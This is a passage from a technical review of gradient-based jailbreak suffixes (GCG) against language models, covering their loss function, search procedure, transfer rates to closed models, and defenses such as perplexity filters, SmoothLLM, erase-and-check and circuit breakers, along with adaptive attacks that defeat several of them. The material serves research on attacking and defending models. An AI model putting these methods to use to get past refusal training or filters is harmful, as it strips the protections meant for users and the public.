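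Both results show that some embeddings can override refusal training. Ordinary text can reach only a small part of the embedding space, so these results did not guarantee that a text attack existed. GCG demonstrated a text attack a month later.

### How GCG works

GCG leaves the harmful request as it is and appends a suffix, typically of 20 tokens. Its proxy objective is an affirmative opening. The attacker wants the reply to start with "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request. Let $x_{1:n}$ be everything the model reads, including the suffix, and let $x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}$ be the $H$ tokens of the desired opening. The loss is

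$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p\left(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}\right) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p\left(x^{\star}_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n},\, x^{\star}_{n+1:n+i-1}\right).$$

Each term in the sum is calculated as if the model had already written the earlier words of the opening, so the attack can compute the whole loss in one run of the model and never has to generate an answer during the search.

Zou and colleagues chose this target over two alternatives. One was a complete harmful answer, but a request has many possible answers, and a suffix tied to one of them would be useless for other requests. The other was the word "Sure" alone, much as Carlini's group had targeted a single token in their attacks using images. But a text suffix might produce "Sure" by changing the subject, for instance by asking for a joke. Restating the request in the opening keeps the model on topic. Zou and colleagues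 assumed that a model that has agreed to answer will go on to answer, which is also how Wei and colleagues explained hand-written jailbreaks that dictate a cheerful first line.

The search repeats one cycle. GCG first computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector of each suffix token:

$$\nabla_{e_{x_i}} \mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) \in \mathbb{R}^{V}.$$

For each position $i$, GCG lists the $k$ tokens with the most negative gradient entries. It then builds a batch of $B$ new suffixes, making each one by picking a random position in the current suffix and replacing the token there with a random one from that position's list. GCG runs the model on the whole batch, computes the exact losses, and keeps the suffix with the lowest loss.

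AutoPrompt works almost the same way as GCG, except that it chooses one position before testing replacements, while GCG compares swaps at all positions. Kolter called GCG about the simplest thing one could do with a gradient on text. He and his colleagues had tried more elaborate methods, but none had worked much better.

### One step by hand

A toy model with five tokens shows why GCG uses the gradient only to list candidate tokens. Suppose a user asks the model to name a color, and the attacker wants the answer to begin with "Blue". The suffix has two tokens, and both start as "!". Each token's embedding is a single number: −1 for "lamp", 0 for "!", 1 for "sea", 2 for "sky" and 5 for "paint". The model adds the first suffix token's number to half of the second's to get $h$. It then computes the score $z = -3 + 4h - h^2$ and gives "Blue" the probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$.

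With two exclamation points, $h$ is 0 and $z$ is −3. The probability of "Blue" is 0.047, and the loss is 3.05. The slope of the loss with respect to $h$ is $(0.047 - 1) \times 4 = -3.81$. Multiplying this slope by a token's number gives the predicted change in the loss if that token replaces the first exclamation point. The predicted change is half as large if it replaces the second. If the list for each position holds two tokens, both lists contain "paint" and "sky", and GCG can test all four swaps.

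| Swap | Predicted change in loss | Actual loss after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| "paint" in first position | −19.05 | 8.00 |
| "paint" in second position | −9.53 | 0.39 |
| "sky" in first position | −7.62 | 0.31 |
| "sky" in second position | −3.81 | 0.69 |

The first prediction is impossible because a loss of 3.05 cannot fall by 19. The slope is accurate only near $h = 0$, and "paint" moves $h$ to 5, well past the point where the score starts to fall. HotFlip would have made that swap and left the attacker worse off. If AutoPrompt had happened to choose the second position, it would have put "paint" there and stopped at a loss of 0.39. GCG puts "sky" in the first position, which raises the probability of "Blue" from 5% to 73%. The gradient was still useful because it kept "lamp", which would have raised the loss in either position, off the list of candidates.

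### The cost, and one suffix for many requests

In the 2023 experiments, GCG tested 512 swaps per step for 500 steps, so one suffix took 256,000 runs of the model, plus 500 gradient computations. The gradient narrowed the choice at each step to 256 candidate tokens for each of 20 positions, or 5,120 swaps, and GCG tested about a tenth of them. Without the gradient, it would have had to choose from all 640,000 single swaps possible with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. PGD, the attack that Mądry's group used to test its CIFAR-10 network, needs only 20 gradient computations for 20 steps. An attack on text therefore needs thousands of times as many runs, and each run uses a far bigger network.

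A suffix made for one request is also of limited use. Zou and colleagues extended the method to look for a single suffix $s$ that works on $m$ requests $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(m)}$ at once:

$$\min_{s} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathcal{L}_j\left(x^{(j)} \,\Vert\, s\right),$$

where $\Vert$ means that the suffix follows the request. Each request has its own affirmative opening, and the search adds up the gradients and losses of all of them. It begins with one request and admits the next when the suffix works on those already included. To cover several models, the attacker adds their losses too, which is straightforward as long as the models divide text into the same tokens. With 25 requests and two models, the total could reach 12.8 million runs, though the gradual start keeps the real figure lower.

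### Results on open models

To measure success, Zou and colleagues built AdvBench, a collection of 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful requests. For a string, the attack must make the model output exactly those words. For a request, any reasonable attempt to comply counts. According to an appendix to *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), the researchers wrote 100 strings and 50 requests themselves, and a version of Vicuna without refusal training produced the rest by imitating five examples at a time. Items produced this way are likely to resemble one another, so the 500 requests are probably less varied than 500 written independently would be.

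Unlike CIFAR-10, AdvBench has no correct labels to compare outputs with. Zou and colleagues allowed for human judgment about whether an answer really complied. For automatic scoring, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) follows their procedure of checking the output for 29 refusal phrases and counts the attack as successful if none appears. This check can count a meaningless reply as a success, or a full set of instructions as a refusal because it mentions that the act is illegal. It would have scored the live GCG demonstration in Kolter's talk as a failure, because ChatGPT supplied the tutorial he had asked for but added that it was illegal.

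GCG made Vicuna output the exact harmful string in 88% of cases, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt with the same number of runs. On Llama 2, which Meta had trained more thoroughly to refuse, GCG succeeded in 57% of cases and AutoPrompt in 3%. GBDA never succeeded on either model.

The results on harmful requests are less one-sided. A single GCG suffix, optimized on 25 requests, worked on 98% of 100 new requests to Vicuna, and so did AutoPrompt's. The algorithm made a large difference only on Llama 2, where GCG succeeded on 84% and AutoPrompt on 35%. Zou and colleagues call AutoPrompt an inferior optimizer, yet it was enough to jailbreak Vicuna almost every time when the target was an affirmative opening. A month earlier, ARCA had succeeded 8% of the time against Vicuna when it had to make the model produce particular toxic words. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but the easier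 goal seems to have mattered at least as much as the better search algorithm.

Surprisingly, suffixes made for individual requests succeeded 56% of the time on Llama 2, while a single suffix made for 25 requests worked on 88% of them. The search for the shared suffix used far more computation. It also could not rely on the peculiarities of one request, which may have pushed it toward a suffix that weakens refusal in general.

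### Transfer to closed models

Nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google could compute gradients on the models behind their chatbots, so Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on two families of open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and added them to requests sent to the closed models. They measured the attack success rate on 388 harmful requests.

| Model | Request alone | Best single suffix | At least one of four suffixes |
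|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column contains the figures people usually quote, and it uses the most lenient measure of success. It counts a request as broken if any of three suffixes worked, or a fourth made by joining the three. The figures for PaLM-2, Google's model, are raised further by a rule that allowed it eight chances to produce a harmful answer. (Elsewhere, the same paper gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4.) The joined suffix transferred unevenly. Alone, it raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 to 79.6%, but on GPT-4 it did worse than a short suffix, because GPT-4 more often failed to interpret the message and responded with a request for clarification.

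Where the suffixes failed on GPT-3.5, one of the researchers reworded the requests by hand, with 30 seconds for each, and the attack then succeeded on nearly all of them. The search could not have found these rewordings because it changes only the suffix.

Zou and colleagues sent their results to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication and expected the particular strings to stop working. On the project's website, they doubted that developers could ever fully patch the underlying weakness, because researchers had struggled with a similar problem in image classifiers for ten years.

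### Why suffixes transfer

Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, so it is in some sense a distilled copy of GPT-3.5, that is, a model trained to imitate GPT-3.5's outputs. Attacks on image classifiers transfer especially well between a network and its distilled copy. The same effect would explain why GPT-3.5 did worst in the table and Claude 2 best, and it would make Claude 2's result less impressive.

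The results in the other columns fit this explanation less well. PaLM-2 was unrelated to Vicuna, yet suffixes optimized on Vicuna alone had a 31.7% success rate against it. Adding Guanaco to the search raised success against Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%, although Guanaco was not a distilled version of Claude. Zou and colleagues said that the best test would be to build distilled versions of Claude and GPT-4 and attack those. As a partial test, they optimized suffixes on LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs. These suffixes had the highest average success rate across a group of closed models. The distillation theory predicts that Claude itself would become easier to attack, which an average over several models cannot show.

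Kolter thought distillation could account for only part of the effect, and he dismissed similar architectures as a cause. He preferred the explanation described earlier, that models trained on much the same text learn the same non-robust features. In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues had also attributed transfer to properties of the data, deriving conditions under which attacks must transfer between linear models.

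Some suffixes may transfer because they contain readable text that other models can follow. A few include fragments that are roughly instructions to begin with the agreeable opening the search was trying to produce. Any model that follows instructions can act on such a fragment, whatever features it has learned. Zou and colleagues had the impression that readable fragments became more common when they optimized over several requests and models together. Suffixes optimized this way would also be expected to transfer best.

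At least part of what GCG finds is specific to the model it attacks. In one long run, success against closed models rose for roughly the first half and then declined, even though the loss on the open models did not get worse. The researchers interpreted this as overfitting, meaning that the search exploited quirks that other models do not share.

### What later studies found

*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, a 2024 workshop paper, reports that a suffix made on one model for one request often works much more widely, so the search may not need many requests and models. Of 50 such suffixes made on Llama 2, the best jailbroke that model on 92% of all harmful requests. The highest rates for suffixes from the same batch were 86% on Mistral, another open model, and 50% on GPT-3.5. A typical suffix did worse. The paper proposes that the successful suffixes not only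 force a particular opening but also switch off refusal itself.

That idea matches a finding about how models represent refusal. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Arditi and colleagues (2024) averaged the activations over a set of harmful prompts, subtracted the average over harmless ones, and called the result the refusal direction. Subtracting this direction from a model's activations made the model refuse harmful requests less often, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

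The 2024 workshop paper added a term to GCG's loss that targets refusal inside the model. On Llama 3, Meta's next generation, plain GCG succeeded 2% of the time and the modified version more than 56%. Suffixes from the modified version also transferred to GPT-3.5 at 86%, to GPT-4 at 36% and to the newer GPT-4o at 22%. The 2023 results had also shown less transfer to newer models.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, carried out the most systematic study of what makes a suffix transfer. (Kolter is one of the group.) They ran GCG 100 times for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four open models and tried every suffix on every other request to the same model, which gave 990,000 trials per model. For each trial they computed how far the suffix pushes the activations away from the refusal direction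 $v$:

$$\Delta = \langle a_{\text{request}}, v \rangle - \langle a_{\text{request + suffix}}, v \rangle.$$

A larger push was associated with more successful jailbreaks on all four models. Each additional standard deviation of push multiplied the odds of a jailbreak by about 3.6 on Llama 3.2 and about 35 on Llama 2. Similarity between the new request and the one used to make the suffix explained almost nothing about whether the suffix worked. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

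These are correlations, but Ball and colleagues also tested the idea by rewarding GCG for a larger push. On Llama 3.2 the success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1%, a real improvement on a very low base. It is hardly surprising that suffixes work when they weaken a model's internal signal to refuse, but it is harder to explain why a meaningless string should weaken that signal in a second model with different weights. The evidence on that question is thinner. Ball and colleagues tested transfer between only two models. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, the more resistant one, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's did on Llama, and too few of Qwen's succeeded to show what made the difference.

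Optimized suffixes transfer less well to more recent closed models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) optimized suffixes for prompt injections, rather than jailbreaks, on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, and tried them on seven other models. The study counted only suffixes that had worked on the original model. These succeeded about 25% to 36% of the time on other Qwen models, with slightly lower rates on the largest ones, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, with a success rate of 7.7% for suffixes optimized over many tasks and 1.9% for those optimized for a single task.

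This counts against shared pretraining data as a complete explanation. All these companies train on large amounts of web text, and if that were enough for suffixes to transfer, one from Qwen should work better against GPT-5. Models within a family share more than that, including how they split text into tokens and much of their later training. Newer closed models may also have stronger training against this kind of attack, in which case the common features could still exist but be hard to exploit. The experiment cannot separate these possibilities, but it does show that suffixes from small open models no longer transfer to leading closed models at the rates seen in 2023.

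### Successors to GCG

Other search methods soon followed GCG, and most need no gradients from the target model. Random search, which Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion brought over from images, changes suffix tokens at random and keeps the changes that raise the target's probability of producing the desired opening. Attacker language models, as in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* by Chao, Robey and colleagues, read each refusal from the target and write a new prompt in ordinary language. Reinforcement learning adjusts the attacker model's weights, making it more likely to write the kinds of prompts that a judge has scored as successful.

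## Defenses borrowed from image classifiers

The first defenses against GCG came out in August and September 2023, within two months of the attack, and most followed designs from image research. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Neel Jain and colleagues at the University of Maryland tested the nearest text equivalents of three standard kinds of image defense: detecting attacks, cleaning the input, and adversarial training. Other groups adapted randomized smoothing and certification to text that autumn.

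### Perplexity filters

Carlini and Wagner had evaded all ten of the image detectors they tested in 2017, so detection had a poor record. But GCG's suffixes usually look like gibberish, and a language model can measure how odd a text is because it assigns a probability to every token. The usual measure is perplexity. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, its logarithm is

$$\log \mathrm{ppl}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p\left(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}\right),$$

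and a perplexity filter rejects any prompt for which this average exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a model gives each token of ordinary text a probability of 0.1 and each token of a suffix a probability of 0.00001. The negative log probability is then 2.3 for an ordinary token and 11.5 for a suffix token. A 10-token request followed by a 20-token suffix averages 8.4 per token, far above the 2.3 of ordinary text. If the attacker makes the ordinary text before the same suffix 100 tokens long, the average drops to 3.8. A windowed filter avoids this dilution by checking the prompt in short chunks, since any chunk inside the suffix still averages 11.5.

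Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any harmful request in AdvBench, so that the filter would flag none of those requests unless a suffix was added. On five open models, the windowed filter caught every GCG attack, and the plain filter missed 1% of attacks on one model. The plain filter also flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter flagged about 9%. A service that dropped every flagged prompt would lose too many honest users, so Jain and colleagues suggested using the filter to decide which prompts need further checks.

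They then attacked the filter themselves by adding perplexity to GCG's loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}.$$

GCG struggled to satisfy both terms, which an optimizer would be expected to do quickly on images. At $\alpha = 0.1$, its suffixes almost always passed the plain filter, but only about a fifth passed the windowed one, and a larger weight made the attack useless. Shorter suffixes did better. With ten tokens, 52% of attacks worked and 32% passed the windowed filter. If the two were independent, about one attack in six would have done both, though a suffix that reads more naturally may also be less likely to work. Jain and colleagues concluded that the defense held even against an attacker who knew about it, at least with the optimizers available in 2023.

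Attackers could use methods that write readable text from the start, so they didn't have to wait for a better optimizer. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) already pointed to two attacks, both named AutoDAN, that get past perplexity filters with natural-looking sequences.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested the filter on Google's models and also found that it worked extremely well against an attack that produces gibberish and poorly against one that produces readable text. Code, web addresses and mathematics can also have high perplexity, so the filter may reject harmless prompts that contain them. Its great advantage is that it needs little extra computation, because the model computes the probabilities anyway. It is therefore a reasonable screen for gibberish attacks, but commercial services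 now rely on trained classifiers for broader detection.

### Paraphrasing and retokenizing

Some defenders of image classifiers used a generative model to encode and reconstruct each picture, hoping to remove the attacker's changes. In the text equivalent, a second language model rewords the prompt, and the target model receives only the paraphrase. Jain and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to reword prompts and measured how often the GCG attack succeeded.

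| Model | GCG attack | GCG attack after paraphrasing | Request with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's benefit to the attacker, but it could not make a model refuse requests that the model would have answered without the suffix (see the Alpaca row). It also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by 10% to 15%, probably in part because GPT-3.5 answered some prompts instead of rewording them.

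An attacker who knows the paraphraser's weights can first find a suffix that breaks the target model, then find a prompt that makes the paraphraser output that suffix word for word. Jain and colleagues used GCG for the second step and got Llama 2, acting as the paraphraser, to reproduce all ten tokens of an adversarial string. Athalye's group had beaten image filters by computing gradients as if the filter did nothing, whereas this attack neutralizes the paraphraser by controlling its output. One reproduced string is only a proof of concept, and the attack would be much harder against a paraphraser whose weights and instructions are secret. A jailbreak that works through its meaning might not need this attack, since a good paraphrase keeps the meaning.

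Retokenizing is a milder change. Many language models build tokens by merging shorter pieces of text, and the defender can skip some merges at random, so that "studying" reaches the model as "study" and "ing". This breaks up the token sequence that GCG optimized without changing the text. Skipping 40% of the merges cut GCG's success from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but raised it from 70% to 78% on Falcon, a third model. Retokenizing also lowered the share of comparisons that Vicuna won on a benchmark of ordinary instructions from 54% to 48%, and raised its compliance with harmful requests that had no suffix from 6% to 11%. Jain and colleagues thought that refusal training had covered only normally tokenized text, which is another case of the mismatched generalization that Wei's group described.

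### SmoothLLM and the arithmetic of voting

Randomized smoothing adds noise to many copies of a picture and takes the majority label. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) adapted it in *SmoothLLM* after noticing that small random changes can break GCG's suffixes. For some kinds of change, altering 10% of the characters in a suffix cut the attack's success rate below 1%.

SmoothLLM makes $N$ copies of the prompt and changes a random share $q$ of the characters in each, without needing to know whether the prompt contains a suffix or where it is. The model answers every copy, and a judge marks each answer as harmful or harmless. The defense then returns one of the answers that agree with the majority. If each copy independently gets a refusal with probability $r$, the chance that the whole defense refuses is

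$$\Pr(\text{refusal}) = \sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t} r^{t} (1-r)^{N-t}.$$

Suppose SmoothLLM uses ten copies of a prompt. If the attack usually breaks when its characters change, so that each copy gets a refusal with probability $r = 0.8$, six or more copies get a refusal 96.7% of the time. SmoothLLM also treats a five-to-five tie as a refusal, which raises the figure to 99.4%. If the attack survives most changes, so that $r = 0.3$, six or more copies get a refusal 4.7% of the time, or 15.0% with ties. A single copy would get a refusal 30% of the time, so the vote makes the model less safe against this attack.

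Voting amplifies whichever outcome is more likely for a single copy, so the defense works only if $r$ is above one half, which depends on the attack. In the experiments on Llama 2, the average attacked prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. Nine wrong characters usually ruin a string that a search has tuned token by token, but a readable paragraph that persuades the model to play a role would probably still be readable with nine typing errors.

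The original method for images does not have this weakness, because its theorem covers every change below a certain length that an attacker could make to the picture, however the attacker found it. Robey and colleagues also give a formula for the chance that their defense works, but they have to assume that the attack fails whenever at least $k$ characters of the suffix change. If an attacker finds a suffix that still works after $k$ or more characters change, the formula no longer applies.

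Their experiments match this account. With more than six copies, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate from 98% on Vicuna and about 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both. Two copies reduced the rates to 13.9% and 3.1%, respectively. Against PAIR, the attack by Chao's group in which a language model rewrites the request, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it reduced it much more on GPT-3.5.

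Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on SmoothLLM. They could not compute gradients through the defense, so they built a differentiable stand-in, ran GCG on it, and transferred the suffixes to the real defense. These did no better than ordinary GCG suffixes, but the attack may have failed only because the stand-in was poor.

Running ten copies takes ten times the computation. The changes also damage ordinary prompts. With 5% of characters changed and twenty copies, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. With heavier changes, the model often replied that the question was a string of unrelated words, and judges that check for standard refusal phrases counted this reply as a successful jailbreak.

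Robey and colleagues argue that the defender still needs far less compute than the attacker, running the model at most about twenty times per prompt, compared with about 256,000 runs to make one GCG suffix. The comparison overstates the defender's advantage a little, because an attacker can reuse a universal suffix on many requests, while the defender has to do the extra runs for every prompt, including harmless ones.

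Later versions change the kind of noise. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) criticizes character changes for reducing ordinary performance too much. It instead uses changes that preserve the prompt's meaning, combining the paraphrase defense with voting. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) adds random noise to the embeddings and takes a vote on each token at the start of the reply. Adding noise to embeddings is closer to the image method, because embeddings, like pixels, can change by tiny amounts.

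### Erase-and-check

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed. Kumar and colleagues obtained one for text with a procedure called erase-and-check, which uses a safety filter (a program that labels a text harmful or safe). The procedure runs the filter on the whole prompt and on each version made by removing the last 1 to $d$ tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter labels any of these versions harmful.

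The proof is short. If an attacker adds a suffix of at most $d$ tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. If the filter recognizes that request as harmful, erase-and-check rejects it with any such suffix $\alpha$. Writing 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "safe", and averaging over requests $P$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\text{erase-and-check}(P+\alpha)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\text{filter}(P)\right] \quad \text{for all } |\alpha| \le d.$$

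With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, and erase-and-check covers them all with 21 runs of the filter. The filter alone can be easy to fool. When Kumar and colleagues used GCG to attack one of their own filters, a small classifier based on DistilBERT, 12 added tokens reduced its detection rate from 100% to zero. The guarantee still holds because erase-and-check also runs the filter on the request with the suffix removed.

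The certified accuracy of erase-and-check is the share of plain harmful requests that the filter catches, so measuring it requires no attack. It was 92% on AdvBench with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 test requests with the DistilBERT classifier. A filter that labeled every text harmful would also score 100%, so the figure means little without the results on safe prompts. Erase-and-check let through at least 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. Both results may overstate how well the method works, because ChatGPT wrote the safe prompts and the DistilBERT classifier was trained on other AdvBench requests, many of which resemble the test requests.

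The number of checks grows quickly if the attacker can put tokens elsewhere in the prompt. For a 30-token prompt and a limit of 20 added tokens, the defender needs 21 checks if the added tokens must come at the end, 411 if they may form a block anywhere in the prompt, and just over a billion if they may be scattered. In the experiments, checking for only six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt, even with the small classifier.

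The guarantee also covers only requests that the filter already recognizes as harmful, with at most $d$ tokens added. It does not cover longer suffixes, harmful requests that the filter misses in their plain form, or requests that the attacker has reworded. For images, the perturbation bound at least roughly describes the set of pictures that look the same to a person, but a limit on suffix length does not describe the set of prompts that an attacker could use to request the same thing.

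In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023), Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues used this gap. They first tried deleting the harmful request and steering the model to a harmful reply with the optimized string alone, but this proved difficult. Then they replaced the revealing words in the request with vague ones and ran GCG with the original harmful opening as its target. In their example, the model began the harmful reply, and the filter flagged neither the vague request nor the optimized string. The proof remains correct because it never covered changed requests. Kumar and colleagues list certificates for such changes as future work. The computation that certificates require was still an obstacle in 2025, according to Schwinn's paper of that year.

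### Adversarial training on suffixes and embeddings

Adversarial training needs a fresh attack for every training example. An attack on an image takes fewer than ten gradient steps, but a single GCG suffix can take hours. Jain and colleagues therefore used human-written attacks from Anthropic's red-teaming collection instead, but GCG's success rate stayed at 95% to 96%. When they also trained the model away from the harmful answers in that collection, the model repeated a single token in reply to almost everything.

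*HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark that compares 18 attack methods on 33 language models, includes R2D2, a model adversarially trained against GCG's suffixes. Its developers made this training efficient enough to be practical and claimed the best robustness to GCG at the time. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found that R2D2 resisted GCG far better than a Mistral model with ordinary refusal training, but resisted PAIR, another attack, only somewhat better. GCG succeeded on 7.8% of requests to R2D2 and 88.7% of requests to the ordinary model. For PAIR, the rates were 59.9% and 69.5%.

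R2D2 also scored 6.00 out of 10 on a conversation test, compared with 7.60 for the ordinary model, though differences in their earlier fine-tuning may explain part of the gap. Image researchers had similarly found that adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training.

A cheaper route is to attack the embeddings, where an optimizer can take small steps again. Schwinn and colleagues needed an average of only 8.8 passes through Llama 2 to find changes to the embeddings that made it begin a harmful answer, and this worked for every request they tried. Xhonneux and colleagues built the training method described earlier on attacks of this kind. Let $e(x)$ be the embeddings of a harmful request, $\hat{y}$ a harmful answer and $y$ a safe one. In outline, the attacker's step finds

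$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \log p_\theta\left(\hat{y} \mid e(x)+\delta\right),$$

and the defender's step adjusts the weights to lower

$$-\log p_\theta\left(y \mid e(x)+\delta^{*}\right) + \text{utility loss}.$$

The utility loss keeps the model answering ordinary questions well. Without such a term, training could most easily lower the first loss by making the model refuse everything. As with images, PGD can find $\delta^{*}$ within a perturbation bound $\varepsilon$. Here the bound is only a training setting. Nobody expects a real attacker to stay within it, and replacing a token can move its embedding much farther.

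It is therefore not obvious that such training should help against text attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues report that the robustness does carry over to attacks on tokens. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyzes mathematically why this happens and uses the analysis to improve the training.

Latent adversarial training moves the attack deeper into the network. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) splits the model into a first part $f$, which turns text into activations, and a second part $g$, which turns activations into output. During training, PGD looks for a bounded change to the activations that pushes the model toward a harmful answer, and the weights adjust so that it gives the harmless one anyway:

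$$\min_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}\left(g_\theta\left(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i\right),\, y_i\right).$$

Researchers are still developing this family of defenses. *MixAT* (2025) combines attacks on embeddings with some attacks on text, at a similar running time. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) continues the work on embeddings. It also describes a 2025 result by Fu and colleagues, who found that training against suffixes of one length can protect against much longer ones, with the protected length growing roughly as the square of the training length. If that holds widely, defenders could train on short suffixes, which take less compute to find. The result would still apply only to suffixes and would not show whether the training helps against readable jailbreaks.

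### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues, working mainly at Gray Swan, proposed circuit breakers as an alternative to adversarial training. They reasoned that many different prompts can trick a model, but that the model must pass through certain internal states to produce a harmful answer. A defense that disrupts those states would not depend on anticipating the prompt.

Their main method, representation rerouting, compares the original model, which stays fixed, with a copy in training. It uses one set of texts with harmful answers and another with ordinary conversations and proper refusals. Let $h(x)$ be the original model's activations on a text and $h'(x)$ the copy's. The loss is

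$$\mathcal{L} = c_s \max\left(0,\; \frac{h(x_s)\cdot h'(x_s)}{\|h(x_s)\|\,\|h'(x_s)\|}\right) + c_r \left\|h(x_r) - h'(x_r)\right\|_2 ,$$

where $x_s$ comes from the harmful set and $x_r$ from the ordinary one. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of activations. If the original activations are (3, 4), an unchanged copy gives a cosine of 1, and a copy with (−4, 3) gives 0, at which point the first term stops pushing. The second term keeps the copy's activations on ordinary text close to the original. Training puts most weight on the first term at the start and equal weight on both by the end. A model trained this way tends to produce incoherent text or a refusal when it starts on a harmful answer.

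The table gives the originally reported attack success rates before and after the researchers added circuit breakers to two open models. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply.

| Attack | Mistral before | Mistral after | Llama 3 before | Llama 3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
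| Embedding attack | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Average of ten tests | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

Circuit breakers did much better than R2D2 against attacks that R2D2 had not trained on, though R2D2 did slightly better against GCG, the attack it had trained on. On a model that accepts pictures, circuit breakers cut compliance by 84% under a PGD attack that could change each color value by up to 32/255, four times the usual CIFAR-10 bound. Zou and colleagues noted that this did not solve the older problem of adversarial examples for image classifiers. Circuit breakers can block content that a model should never produce, but they can't stop an attacker from changing a classifier's label from "cat" to "guacamole", because neither label is harmful.

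Scores on ordinary benchmarks fell by less than 1%, but refusals of ordinary conversations rose from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama 3.

A month later, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) re-examined the embedding result in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. The original attack had no perturbation bound, so it could replace the embeddings with anything. On images, the failure of an unbounded attack is a standard sign of a faulty test, as the 2018 audit had warned. Schwinn and Geisler changed the attack to use only the sign of the gradient at each step, start the search from a sentence in plain language instead of a row of the letter "x", and sample up to 20 answers per request during the search.

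The first two changes raised the success rate from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral and from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama 3. All three together raised it to 100% on both models. They did not tune any settings. Counting the best of 20 answers favors the attack and gives the judge more chances to err, so they checked 20 of the answers marked harmful by hand. They found one mistake, but other answers to the same request were harmful.

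The same attack also succeeded every time on Vicuna, Llama 2 and an ordinary Mistral model, so circuit breakers gave no measurable protection on this test. How much this matters depends on whether the attacker has the model's weights, which embedding attacks require. Schwinn and Geisler agreed with Zou's group that these attacks are unrealistically strong for a closed model. Someone who has the weights can also remove refusal training by fine-tuning, without any attack on the inputs. The re-evaluation therefore refutes the claim about embedding attacks but does not affect the 2.5% figure for GCG on Llama 3.

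It did give reason to doubt the other figures, since the same researchers had run all the original tests. Schwinn and Geisler mentioned early reports of people bypassing circuit breakers by hand with simple changes to text formatting. They also planned adaptive text attacks, the kind Nasr's group used to test twelve defenses in October 2025.

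## Testing a defense when no attack algorithm is reliable

To show that a defense works, someone has to try hard to break it and fail. Nasr and colleagues borrow their standard for trying hard from computer security, where the attacker knows how the defense works and has plenty of computing power. They count a defense as broken even if breaking it takes a cluster of graphics processors 24 hours, because they are testing whether it can be broken, not how much computation that takes. Cryptography also relies on attackers not having enough computation, but breaking it would take more than any existing technology can provide.

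Image researchers could follow this rule with little effort because a well-designed run of gradient descent was close to a complete test, as Mądry's experiment with random starting points had suggested. Faulty attacks also tended to be easy to detect. For instance, they sometimes failed even with no perturbation bound.

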